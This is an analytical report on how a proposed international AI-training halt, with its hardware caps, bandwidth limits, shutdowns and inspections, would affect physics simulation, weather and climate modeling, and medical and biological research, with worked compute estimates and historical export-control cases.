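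A hypothetical example shows how much a limit of one megabit per second on links between pods of chips would slow physics simulations. Suppose each chip handles a block of 500 × 500 × 500 cells and stores five FP64 numbers (40 bytes) per cell, for density, energy and three components of momentum. A pod of 128 chips, arranged 8 by 4 by 4, then covers 16 billion cells, with 40 million of them on its outer surface. The pod must send the data for those surface cells, 1.6 gigabytes, to its neighbors at every step. This takes about a thirtieth of a second on a 400-gigabit link and more than three and a half hours on a one-megabit link. If the arithmetic for each step takes a tenth of a second, a run of 10,000 steps lasts about 20 minutes on the normal network and four years on the limited one.

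The example also shows why a better choice of limit wouldn't solve the problem:

| Work done by a pod of 128 chips | Data sent or received each second |
|---|---|
| Answering questions with text | 85 kilobytes |
| *Proposed limit* | *125 kilobytes* |
| Training with much more economical methods | 13 megabytes |
| The invented simulation | 16 gigabytes |
| Training with ordinary methods | 131 gigabytes |

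A limit that allowed the simulation would have to be more than a thousand times the rate at which Scher and Thiergart think training might still be practical. Programmers could reduce the simulation's traffic somewhat, for instance halving it by sending edge values in FP32, but not by a factor of 100,000, because a block with outdated edge values soon gives wrong answers. Training traffic can be cut further because a model can still improve when its updates are approximate or late.

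The damage would be limited to simulations that need more than one pod. A pod of 128 H100s is eight times the 16-chip limit, so many university projects would fit inside one. Researchers who run the same program hundreds of times with different settings could also put each run in its own pod. Getting the results out would be slow, however. One full snapshot of the hypothetical simulation takes up 640 gigabytes, which would take 59 days to transfer at a megabit per second. Scher and Thiergart found the same problem with AI, where loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days. They therefore proposed a physical switch that returns the pod to full speed for short periods, perhaps every 48 hours. This would solve the problem for simulations that fit in a pod but not for larger ones, which need the fast links at every step.

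The draft makes bandwidth limits optional, so inspectors could leave a physics laboratory's links unrestricted. They would then need another way to confirm that the laboratory wasn't training a large model.

### Limits on speed and precision

Two standard tests suggest that the draft's possible caps on arithmetic speed and on memory speed would affect science quite differently. Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 ranking, solves a large, dense set of equations and keeps the arithmetic units busy. HPCG solves the sparse equations typical of many physical simulations, in which each unknown depends on only a few others, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine leads the HPCG ranking too, with 0.022 exaflops, and El Capitan is second with 0.017. On HPCG, each machine reaches only about 1% of its Linpack speed.

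Halving a chip's peak arithmetic speed would hardly slow a program that behaves like HPCG, while halving the chip's memory speed would nearly double the running time. Programs that behave like Linpack would slow down mainly because of a cap on arithmetic speed. A regulator who wanted to spare most simulations would therefore cap arithmetic speed rather than memory speed, though this would also slow permitted AI work.

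Disabling FP8 and FP16 would not affect most simulations, but it would affect those that use mixed precision. These do most of their calculations in fast, rough arithmetic and correct the result in slower, more precise arithmetic. To solve a large set of equations, the computer first finds an approximate answer in FP16. It then uses FP64 to calculate how far this answer is from satisfying the equations, solves roughly for a correction, adds it and repeats. If each round adds three correct digits, five rounds give nearly the full accuracy of FP64.

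Mixed precision makes LineShine 3.6 times faster on a benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware, and machines with AI accelerators gain more. Real programs usually gain less than benchmarks because only part of their work can use lower precision. A rule that left FP32 available would preserve some of the benefit, perhaps by doubling speed on a chip like the H100, which performs FP32 arithmetic twice as fast as FP64.

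A ban on low-precision arithmetic at research sites would take away more from newer chips. A table in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, by Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, lists NVIDIA's H200, a close relative of the H100, at 989 trillion FP16 operations per second and the 2026 Vera Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion. Both run FP64 at 33 trillion, not counting the H200's matrix units. A physicist who can use only FP64 gets almost nothing from the newer chip's extra arithmetic, though its faster memory helps. Dongarra and colleagues expect future programs to do most of their arithmetic at low precision, with a small FP64 part to check and correct it. A permanent ban would keep research sites from running such programs, and the loss to science would grow as more scientists rewrote their programs this way.

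### Switching a machine off

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Lux supercomputer is an example of what a national laboratory could lose under the draft's power-off rule. Lux provides about 3.5 million node-hours a year, a node-hour being one hour's use of one of its 500 or so servers. In a month without power, scientists and their partners would lose about 290,000 node-hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026), about half of the machine's time supports a US government program for AI-assisted science and the rest goes to AMD, so an outage would also affect a private company.

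AMD and the US Department of Energy agreed on $1 billion for two supercomputers, the first of which is Lux. If Lux accounts for half of that and serves for five years, each idle month wastes about $8 million of equipment, not counting the salaries of people who can't do their work. Shutdowns would save some electricity. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, so shutting it down for a month would save about 21,000 megawatt-hours.

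Most research can wait a month, but a longer shutdown would be much more damaging because supercomputers age quickly. A laboratory that had to wait three to seven years for engineers to develop and install on-chip monitoring could lose nearly the whole working life of its machine. This would depend on whether inspectors accepted cruder methods in the meantime.

### How inspectors could tell simulation from training

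Most verification research has tried to distinguish AI training from AI inference. An inspector at a supercomputing center instead has to determine whether a machine used mainly for physics is also training a large model. Several methods could help, but none is sufficient alone.

The simplest method is for the operator to log which program each job ran, on how many chips and for how long, so that inspectors can check that the unexplained time is too short for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Larger machines need more complete logs. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would need 117 days for a banned run, so a log that reliably explained 70% of the year would be enough. A machine with 10,000 would need only 1.2 days, so its log would have to explain more than 99.6% of the year. A run at the approval threshold would take the larger machine only 17 minutes,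 so no realistic log could rule it out.

Inspectors also need to know that the log is true, so they could rerun a sample of jobs on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. Simulations are reasonably well suited to this because most save their state at intervals, so inspectors could rerun a short stretch instead of the whole job. They would have to accept small differences, because when thousands of chips add up numbers, the order of the additions can vary between runs and change the rounding. Scher and Thiergart think that building a computer trusted by two rival states would itself be hard. Scientists would also have to hand over their programs and data, which an astronomer might not mind but a company simulating a new engine would.

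Inspectors would learn less from power meters and network monitors. In a simulation, each chip exchanges data mostly with a few neighbors at every step. In the most common kind of training run, every group of chips has to combine its updates with those of all the others. The two could therefore produce different patterns in network traffic, and perhaps in power use. Researchers have not yet shown that they can reliably tell these patterns apart when the operator is a government with reason to cheat, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's programs to learn what patterns legitimate work produces on that machine.

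Machines used legitimately for both simulation and AI are the hardest to judge. Oak Ridge built Lux for traditional simulation and for AI training and inference, and many scientists now train small neural networks on the output of their simulations. A power meter on the whole building can't separate the two kinds of work, so a laboratory might have to run its AI on a separate machine elsewhere. It would then have to move large amounts of data between the machines, and a neural network could no longer steer a simulation as it ran, except on a small scale.

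A newer approach would depend less on access to the operator's programs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, concerns how a cluster's operator could prove to an auditor that no undeclared work ran there. The method yields raw evidence of how the cluster was used, so inspectors would still have to check whether the work matched the operator's description and whether the rules allowed it.

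The other approach attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. It could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips it may communicate with, and it would destroy the chip if someone opened the case. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Other experts' estimates, reported in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, vary widely. Some think production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. A plan for research computing shouldn't assume the optimistic figure, especially since engineers would have to adapt the device to each type of chip. Supercomputers use a greater variety of chips than AI companies do, and few manufacturers would make a special version for LineShine's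 central processors.

The people who use a university machine are the other source of evidence. Hundreds of researchers may have accounts on it, they apply for time for named projects, and most publish their results. An undeclared training run would take time that these users expected, and some of them would probably notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblower programs would still work if developers spread a project over many small clusters, where inspections are weaker. It also suggests that inspectors could check the design of a data center, as International Atomic Energy Agency staff do for nuclear plants, to confirm that it has no hidden rooms.

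Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, and that inspectors with physical access would have to do the checking until those methods are ready. Civil research centers could probably tolerate inspections of their machine rooms, more paperwork for each job and some delay. The burden would be heaviest for centers too small to employ anyone to handle it.

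### Machines that do secret work

El Capitan helps the United States maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. According to SlashGear's *The Top Supercomputer In The World Is Also The Largest*, it also runs simulations for the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. An inspector who reran a sample of its jobs would see how American warheads behave. No US government would allow this, and China wouldn't allow it on its own machines. Rerunning jobs, the most thorough way to verify a halt, is therefore unavailable at the sites each side has the most reason to worry about.

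At such sites, the draft's lighter checks would mean more automatic measurements and fewer foreign visitors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that would suit this approach. They report a chip's energy use and communication without revealing anything about the calculation, which makes them acceptable but limits what they can prove. The board also suggests neutral data centers built jointly by the rival states, which would help with commercial secrets but not with weapons work.

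An astronomy center could end up with stricter checks than El Capitan, a weapons laboratory's supercomputer, because weapons laboratories have veto-holding governments to negotiate for them and astronomy centers do not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treating facilities differently could look unfair and weaken support for the agreement.

Countries may struggle to agree even on a list of machines. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale systems, machines of at least one exaflop, but no longer took part in the ranking. China's LineShine entered the following June, which Tom's Hardware called "a deliberate change of posture". An agreement would require China to declare its other exascale systems and the United States to declare any secret machines.

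### What existing chip controls did to research computing

The United States has restricted some Chinese supercomputing centers for years, which gives the closest available evidence of how chip controls affect research computing. In an early case described by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the US government put the supercomputer maker Sugon and several related companies on its Entity List. American exporters need a license to sell to anyone on that list. In April 2021 the government added seven more organizations, including the national supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou (Federal Register, 2021). Janes reported that the stated reason was their involvement in building supercomputers for China's military and for weapons programs. The government later listed a company tied to the Shanghai Supercomputer Center, according to Cao's *new US sanctions against 31 Chinese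 entities put supercomputing under the spotlight*.

The listed center in Shenzhen now runs LineShine, the top-ranked supercomputer in the world, which has a Chinese processor, network and operating system. The center installed it in 2025, about four years after the listing. For the same amount of Linpack work, LineShine uses about 17% more electricity than El Capitan but only half as much as Aurora, an American machine with Intel chips. It gains less from mixed precision than machines with AI accelerators do, but it leads on HPCG, a test closer to real simulations than Linpack.

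This record shows that controls on a large country with its own chip industry don't necessarily keep its best scientists from having excellent machines. China might still have built such a machine sooner or more cheaply with American chips, but outsiders can't tell, because it kept its fastest systems off the ranking for years. The effect on the hundreds of smaller Chinese clusters may also have been quite different, since an ordinary university doesn't get the money and engineers that a national flagship does.

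A global halt would also make it harder for countries to respond as China did, by designing their own chips. China could do this because American rules don't bind Chinese factories. Under the MIRI draft, factory monitoring and limits on chip research would apply in China too. Countries outside the agreement would face an embargo like the one on Shenzhen, and few of them could build a replacement for NVIDIA's chips in four years, or at all. Their universities would have to rent time on machines in member states, for as long as those states allowed it.

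The US government also tried to write a rule that spared research. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced AI chips and capped how many most countries could receive. But a buyer outside embargoed countries such as China could receive about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year without a license, and these didn't count toward the national cap. The government said most orders were this small and that typical buyers included universities, medical institutions and research organizations. They didn't need to prove what the chips were for, since the exemption depended on the size of the order.

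That allowance was about a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit because the diffusion rule was meant to keep very large AI data centers out of certain countries, while the MIRI draft is meant to stop much smaller training runs everywhere. A university with 1,700 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, so a halt that adopted the diffusion rule's allowance would carry a much greater risk of banned training. Exempting buyers by size could still help in a halt, for example by giving clusters just above the limit yearly visits instead of requiring them to move.

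The diffusion rule provides no evidence of how well such an exemption works. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so no university ever had to rely on the exemption.

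## What would happen to weather forecasting and climate modeling?

Weather services and climate centers run some of the largest civilian simulations. The MIRI draft's hardware rules could limit their computing power and therefore how finely their simulations can divide the atmosphere. Some forecasters have also relied on neural networks since 2025, so the draft's training rules would affect them too, even though those rules don't cover traditional simulations.

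### How a forecast works on a grid

Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells a few kilometers wide, stacked in about a hundred layers. Each cell has its own temperature, humidity, air density and wind. The program starts from an estimate of the current weather based on data from satellites, balloons and ground stations. It then uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate the values in every cell a short time later, and repeats. A ten-day forecast takes 11,520 steps of 75 seconds each. Each chip handles one patch of the atmosphere, and at every step the chips exchange values along the edges of their patches.

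Halving a model's horizontal grid spacing doubles the number of cells both east to west and north to south, so there are four times as many. The time step also has to shrink by about half, because the calculation breaks down if air or a pressure wave crosses more than about one cell in a step. If the number of vertical layers stays the same, the model needs about eight times as much computation.

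Going from 24 km to 3 km takes three halvings of the grid spacing, each of which multiplies the work by eight, so the work grows 512 times. A forecast that takes ten minutes at 24 km would take three and a half days at 3 km on the same machine. Real programs follow this rule closely. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, refined a German-led climate model called ICON from 10 km to 1.25 km, which is also three halvings. The finer grid had 64 times as many cells, and the time step fell from 75 seconds to 10, so the work grew about 480 times.

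Because of the same rule, moderate cuts in computing are less harmful than they sound. A center that lost half its computing power could keep the same schedule by coarsening a 3 km grid to 3.8 km, and one that lost 90% could keep it with a 6.5 km grid.

Forecasters also need computing power for repeated runs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics model 50 times from slightly different starting points to estimate the forecast's uncertainty. In June 2023 it reduced the grid spacing of this set of runs, called an ensemble, from about 18 km to about 9 km, according to *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026). By the eightfold rule, halving the spacing again with the same computing power would allow only six runs instead of 50.

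### What finer grids show

A typical thunderstorm is too small for a model with 24 km cells to simulate, so modelers add a statistical formula that estimates how much rain and heat such storms produce on average. With cells around 3 km wide, a model can begin to calculate the storms' rising air directly. Kilometer-scale grids also let scientists see winds shaped by individual mountain ranges, ocean eddies, and how rainfall varies between light and intense. Klocke and colleagues included vegetation and ocean life in their model, so they could follow how such local weather changes how much carbon land and sea absorb.

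The benefit of finer resolution is easy to see on small islands. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) describes a 124-year simulation of the global atmosphere at 2.6 km, made to support French climate services. Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean, is smaller than one cell of a 100 km grid but covers roughly 240 cells at 2.6 km. With the finer grid, a planner there could tell the wet side of a mountain from the dry side.

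### What today's machines achieve

Climate scientists measure a model's speed in simulated days per day of computing. Klocke and colleagues collected the leading results and used the eightfold rule to estimate how fast each model would run at 1.25 km on the same hardware:

| Model | Grid spacing | What it simulates | Machine | Simulated days per day | Estimate at 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
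| SCREAM | 3.25 km | Atmosphere, land | 87% of Frontier, United States | 458 | 26 |
| NICAM | 3.5 km | Atmosphere, land | 26% of Fugaku, Japan | about 365 | 17 |
| ICON | 1.25 km | Atmosphere, land, ocean | 95% of LUMI, Finland | 69 | 69 |
| ICON with carbon cycle | 1.25 km | Atmosphere, land, vegetation, ocean, ocean life | 85% of JUPITER, Germany | 146 | 146 |

At the speed in the last row, simulating thirty years takes 75 days on 20,480 chips. It takes about eleven months on 2,048 chips, the fewest on which the team could fit the model. Each chip includes a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so even the smallest setup is more than a hundred times the 16-chip limit. It would also fill sixteen of the 128-chip pods in Scher and Thiergart's example, and the slow links between pods would make the model too slow to be useful.

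With the same computing power, scientists can run longer simulations on coarser grids. *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) used thirty-year simulations of a warming world, at a resolution of 9 to 10 km in the atmosphere and 5 km in the ocean.

Klocke and colleagues calculate that the whole of JUPITER could run six thirty-year simulations at 1.25 km in a little under half a year. The six would cover two scenarios of future warming, with three runs of each to separate the effect of warming from natural variation. Shutting JUPITER down would therefore prevent about one thirty-year run per month.

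A freeze on chip improvement would do more harm in the long run. Halving the grid spacing again, to about 0.6 km, would cut the speed to 18 simulated days per day, and a single thirty-year run would occupy most of JUPITER for twenty months. If a thirty-year halt left chips fourteen times slower than they would otherwise have been, as in the earlier illustration of 10% and 20% yearly growth, scientists who could have used a 1.25 km grid would have to use one of about 3 km. They could still simulate large thunderstorms but would lose much of the detail in smaller storms and valleys. If they kept the finer grid, they could do only one-fourteenth as many runs.

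Better programming could make up part of the loss, and the MIRI draft wouldn't restrict it. Klocke and colleagues made the land and vegetation part of ICON eight to ten times faster by changing how the program launches work on the GPU. They also moved the ocean calculations onto processors that would otherwise have been mostly idle. These gains eventually run out, though, because ICON, like many simulations, already spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

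### AI weather models

An AI weather model learns patterns from past weather instead of calculating the physics. ECMWF runs one called AIFS alongside its physics model, the IFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that entered service in August 2025. That version learned from the 1979 to 2022 portion of ERA5, a global record of past weather that ECMWF makes by fitting a physics model to historical observations. AIFS uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours from now, then uses its own prediction as input for the next six hours, and so on.

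AIFS has cells about 28 km wide, three times as wide as those of the IFS, but it usually forecasts better. In tests on 2023 weather in the Northern Hemisphere, its medium-range forecasts were as accurate as IFS forecasts made 12 to 24 hours closer to the event. It does worse on heavy rain, forecasting more than 10 mm too rarely, because it was trained to minimize average squared error, which rewards blurred, cautious predictions. It can still give useful warnings of extremes. In one example chosen by its developers, it predicted the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS, although its training data contained no similar event.

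Whether AI or physics-based models forecast better seems to depend on the variable and the region. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which presents Google's latest weather model, describes AI models' lead over ECMWF's physics ensemble as generally quite large. But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's own AI and physics ensembles on wind speed ten meters above the ground and found the physics ensemble substantially better at every forecast length. Earlier ECMWF scores put the AI ensemble ahead in the tropics and the northern middle and high latitudes but behind in the south.

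Researchers are also combining the two in hybrid forecasts, where the AI model steers the large-scale weather patterns in the physics model, which still calculates the smaller ones. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) found that this improved on the physics ensemble alone. For single forecasts, *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) found that the hybrid kept sharper detail than AIFS. If hybrids turn out to be best, forecasters will need both AI models and the supercomputers that run physics models.

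Once trained, AI models need very little computing power to run. *AIFS* (2024) reports that its model makes a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single A100, whereas a physics forecast needs something like a thousand processors. In *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025), Norway's weather service estimated that one three-day regional forecast takes about 5 watt-hours with its AI model and 2,300 with its physics model, and found the AI model about as skillful. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) claims that NVIDIA's model scores better than ECMWF's physics ensemble with a sixtieth of the computing.

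During a halt, a weather service could run AIFS on one unmonitored GPU while inspectors kept its main computer switched off. But AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of current weather produced by ECMWF's physics system, so at least one center would have to keep a large computer running and share its results. An order that switched off the computers at all such centers at once would stop most AI forecasts too.

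### How much computing the training takes

Moldovan and colleagues trained AIFS for about three days on A100 chips. They used batches of 16 examples and split each example across four chips, which implies 64 chips. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion FP16 operations per second, so multiplying chips, speed and time gives a total of at most about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the chips were busy half the time, which is the assumption in the MIRI draft, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

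*U-Cast* (2026) lists the hardware behind two larger models. ECMWF trained the first full-resolution version of its AI ensemble for seven days on 128 H100s. FourCastNet 3 took 78 hours on 1,024 H100s, plus two shorter rounds of further training that added only about 5%:

| Model | FLOP at full chip speed | FLOP at half speed | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS, single forecast | 5 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | Below 10²²: no approval needed |
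| AIFS, ensemble | 7.7 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²² | Between 10²² and 10²⁴: approval needed |
| FourCastNet 3 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ | Between 10²² and 10²⁴: approval needed |

None of the three training runs would be illegal, and the largest is at less than a third of the ban threshold. For the smallest model, the hardware rule is stricter than the training rule. Its 64 A100s equal about 20 H100s, so ECMWF would need a declared facility to repeat a training run that needs no approval. It could instead use 16 H100s and wait a little under four days, if the model fitted in their memory.

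### Would a freeze on AI methods stop these models improving?

Weather researchers could keep inventing methods for their field, because the MIRI draft's research exemption covers climate modeling and presumably forecasting as well. The whitelist of approved techniques is a greater obstacle. A forecaster could test a new technique on a small model without permission, but officials would have to add it to the list before the forecaster could train an ensemble of the current size.

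The 2025 update to AIFS suggests that much improvement is possible without new methods. Its scores rose by around 4 to 6% over the previous version. Moldovan and colleagues attribute most of the gain, except in rainfall, to more training data and to the use of recent ECMWF weather estimates in the last stage of training. Forecasters would still get another year of data every year during a halt.

Rain forecasts improved for a different reason. The old version often predicted tiny or negative amounts of rain where none fell. The new one has a final step that turns every negative value into zero, which made it much easier for the model to learn when to forecast no rain. When the team retrained the model without that step, its rain forecasts were about as good as the old version's. The step uses a standard neural network function, so officials would probably have approved it quickly, but a less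 familiar idea could wait longer.

Over decades, a freeze on general methods would probably slow progress even with a generous exemption for weather research. AIFS is built around a transformer, the same kind of neural network that underlies language models, and weather researchers would no longer get new designs of that kind from the rest of the field. It's hard to estimate how much they would lose. AIFS was trained with far less compute than the largest language models, so its designers may have years of improvement left from scaling up known methods.

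How far forecasters could scale up their models depends on how much more computing finer resolution would take, which is uncertain. ECMWF's full-resolution ensemble has cells about a quarter as wide as an earlier version's and took 3.5 times as much computing to train. If the next fourfold refinement, from 28 km to 7 km, also took 3.5 times as much, training would need about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP at full chip speed, and inspectors could approve it under the ordinary rules. If computing grew in proportion to the number of cells, training would need 16 times as much as the current ensemble, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and ECMWF would need an exemption from the ban.

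Delays in approving training runs could matter as much as refusals. Moldovan and colleagues recommend retraining AIFS regularly on recent data, partly because each upgrade of the physics model changes the starting estimates AIFS receives. The final training stage for the single-forecast model is small enough to need no approval. Updates to larger models could exceed 10²² FLOP and would then have to wait for inspectors, unless officials exempted them.

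### India's request for a Cray

In the 1980s the United States restricted India's access to weather supercomputers because they could also help design nuclear weapons. India wanted at least two machines from the American company Cray to forecast the summer monsoon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Some Americans also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. Negotiators were deadlocked for a year before reaching a tentative deal in December 1986 on safeguards for one $15 million machine.

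They signed the final agreements in October 1987, according to Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. By then a severe drought had affected nearly two-thirds of India and more than 300 million people, according to ThePrint's *Delayed rains, a supercomputer & Rajiv Gandhi under pressure*. The US government would release the X-MP/14 but not the more powerful X-MP/24, according to a minister's account in the record of India's upper house, Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). The minister said that the smaller machine met India's needs and had identical processors. It had one processor and the X-MP/24 had two, so by the eightfold rule Indian forecasters would have needed a grid about a quarter coarser to finish in the same time.

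The safeguards restricted Indian users more than the machine's smaller size did. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine stayed under direct American security at the forecasting center in New Delhi until 1994, and that the United States blocked its use for space and nuclear research. A press account on a Cray history site, *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), adds that Indian aeronautical engineers were also refused access. Cray officials cited that refusal as proof that the safeguards worked.

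India responded by building its own machines. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which completed the PARAM 8000 supercomputer in 1991 by linking many modest processors. The country's main nuclear laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, built a similar machine called Anupam. Indian forecasters eventually got American supercomputers as well. R&D World's *India's Ministry of Earth Sciences deploys new Cray XC40 supercomputers* describes two machines from a $67 million contract with Cray, together India's largest supercomputing resource at the time.

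The case shows that inspectors can supervise a weather computer for years while forecasters keep using it, which supports the MIRI draft's approach. But strict supervision also meant that aeronautical engineers lost a machine that might have helped them. Under the draft, such engineers could still run their simulations. The draft would be stricter toward a country that tried to follow India's example, because the covered-cluster rule is meant to catch the linking of many modest chips.

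### What better forecasts are worth

In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) estimated the value of accurate forecasts by comparing twelve years of US death records with temperature forecasts. More people died when the forecast was milder than the actual weather, presumably because people prepared less for heat or cold. Forecasts that were too extreme didn't prevent as many deaths, so errors increased deaths overall. They estimate that forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 American lives a year, and that the public would pay $112 billion for that improvement over the rest of the century.

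Suppose a halt denied US forecasters a 5% gain in accuracy, roughly what one AIFS update added, though the two studies measure accuracy differently. If lives saved rose in proportion to accuracy, the loss would be about 220 American lives a year. The estimate covers only deaths from heat and cold in one rich country. It leaves out storms, floods and crops, so it is of little use for judging what a better monsoon forecast is worth to Indian farmers.

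## What would happen to medicine and drug research?

Hospitals use computers to turn scans into pictures, chemists use them to simulate how drugs bind to proteins, and biologists use them to train AI models on proteins and genes. The MIRI draft would hardly affect the hospitals. It would move some chemists' computers into monitored buildings, and it would stop biologists from training successors to their largest models unless officials granted an exemption. The loss to patients would depend on how much such models have improved drug development, which clinical trials have so far only partly shown.

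### Hospital equipment

A CT scanner takes X-ray views of the body from many angles, and its computer combines them into a three-dimensional picture. A large picture has 500 slices of 512 × 512 points, or about 131 million points. If the computer combines 1,000 views for each point and uses 20 operations per view, it needs about 2.6 trillion operations. An H100 running FP32 at full speed would finish these in about 0.04 seconds. Some newer methods repeat the calculation to remove noise, but a hundred repetitions would take only about four seconds, so one ordinary graphics card is enough for a scanner.

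Radiotherapy planning takes more computation. The software calculates how much radiation each small cube of the body would absorb, then repeatedly adjusts the beams to hit the tumor and spare healthy tissue. The most accurate programs trace the paths of millions of simulated particles, which a single GPU can usually do in minutes. Patient records mainly need reliable storage, which ordinary servers without AI chips can provide.

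A large hospital might own fifty high-end graphics cards across its scanners, planning systems and radiologists' workstations. Read literally, the draft would make the hospital a covered cluster, and it could not practically move its scanners to a data center. Negotiators could fix this by counting only chips that share computing work.

Repairs are a more practical worry. A technician who replaces a scanner's failed graphics card is arguably transferring an AI chip, so the 14-day notice rule in Scher and colleagues' draft would apply. The draft lets owners report emergency transfers afterward if they are "undertaken for safety or security reasons". A hospital with only one CT scanner could plausibly claim this exception, but an explicit exemption for medical devices would be safer. Hospitals in countries outside the agreement would be worse off, since a new scanner might need an export permit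 because of the chips inside it.

Hospitals that train their own AI could need approval for smaller training runs than they expect. Training the Moorfields eye-disease model on 16 A100s for 30 days, for example, would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP if the chips ran at full speed and 6.5 × 10²¹ at half speed. The approval threshold is 10²² FLOP, so the training would need approval in the first case but not the second. Doctors could keep using the finished model in either case.

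### Simulating molecules

To see whether a drug might work, chemists simulate it together with the protein it should attach to and the surrounding water, perhaps 100,000 atoms. The computer calculates the force on every atom from its chemical bonds and the pull of nearby charges, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats the calculation. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a single microsecond takes 500 million steps. A fast GPU might need four days to run them.

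Drug companies often want to know which of two similar molecules binds more tightly to a protein. In a free-energy calculation, a program gradually changes one molecule into the other, once inside the protein and once in plain water, and adds up the energy differences. Suppose each change is simulated in 12 stages of 5 nanoseconds. The two changes then require 120 simulated nanoseconds, which takes about half a day on one GPU, so comparing 1,000 candidates takes about 480 GPU-days.

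The 16-chip limit would slow this work less than it seems if a chemistry group used high-end gaming cards instead of H100s. Most of these programs use FP32 arithmetic, which a high-end gaming card does about as fast as an H100. The draft counts the gaming card as only a third of an H100 because it scores chips on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. A group could therefore keep 48 gaming cards, just under the limit, and finish the 1,000 comparisons in ten days, compared with a month on 16 H100s.

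Larger drug companies would exceed the limit and have to run their simulations in declared facilities, but the training rules wouldn't cover these simulations. Even the slow links that Scher and Thiergart considered would do little harm to free-energy calculations, since each GPU works independently and its result is a single number. Researchers who want to study how the atoms move would have more trouble. Saving the position of every atom 2,500 times a day produces about 3 gigabytes per GPU, so a pod of 128 GPUs would produce about 35 times as much data as a one-megabit link could carry, and they would have to analyze the motion inside the pod.

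A freeze on chip improvement would hold chemists back more over time. Some proteins change shape over about a millisecond, and simulating a millisecond on one of today's GPUs would take eleven years. On a chip fourteen times faster, which is the gap in the earlier illustration of a thirty-year halt, the same simulation would take between nine and ten months.

### How much computing biology models need

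AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with the molecules attached to it. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates new proteins. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, works on DNA and can propose new sequences. In May 2026, the nonprofit Biohub released ESMC, a family of protein models, for open use, along with ESMFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes.

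Developers have published training compute totals for some of these models. EvolutionaryScale gave 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of ESM3, and Biohub's *ESMC 6B* (2026) gives 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest ESMC. Totals for the others have to be estimated.

A common rule estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of a model's parameters and by the number of tokens, or pieces of data, in its training. The six counts the operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, according to Info Data's *Un anno di Evo 2* (2026), so the rule gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same rule comes within about 6% of Biohub's own figure for ESMC. For AlphaFold 3, about 20 days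 on 256 A100s at half speed would come to 7 × 10²² FLOP. That fits Epoch AI's finding that the top protein language models, such as the ESM family, use about ten times as much training compute as specialized ones like AlphaFold.

| Model | What it does | Training FLOP | Position under the MIRI draft without a carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC, smallest | Reads proteins | 1.26 × 10²² | Approval needed |
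| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts molecular shapes | about 7 × 10²² (estimate) | Approval needed |
| ESMC, largest | Reads proteins | 2.37 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Reads and designs proteins | about 6 × 10²³ (estimate) | Approval needed |
| ESM3, largest | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Evo 2 | Reads and writes DNA | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ (estimate) | Banned |

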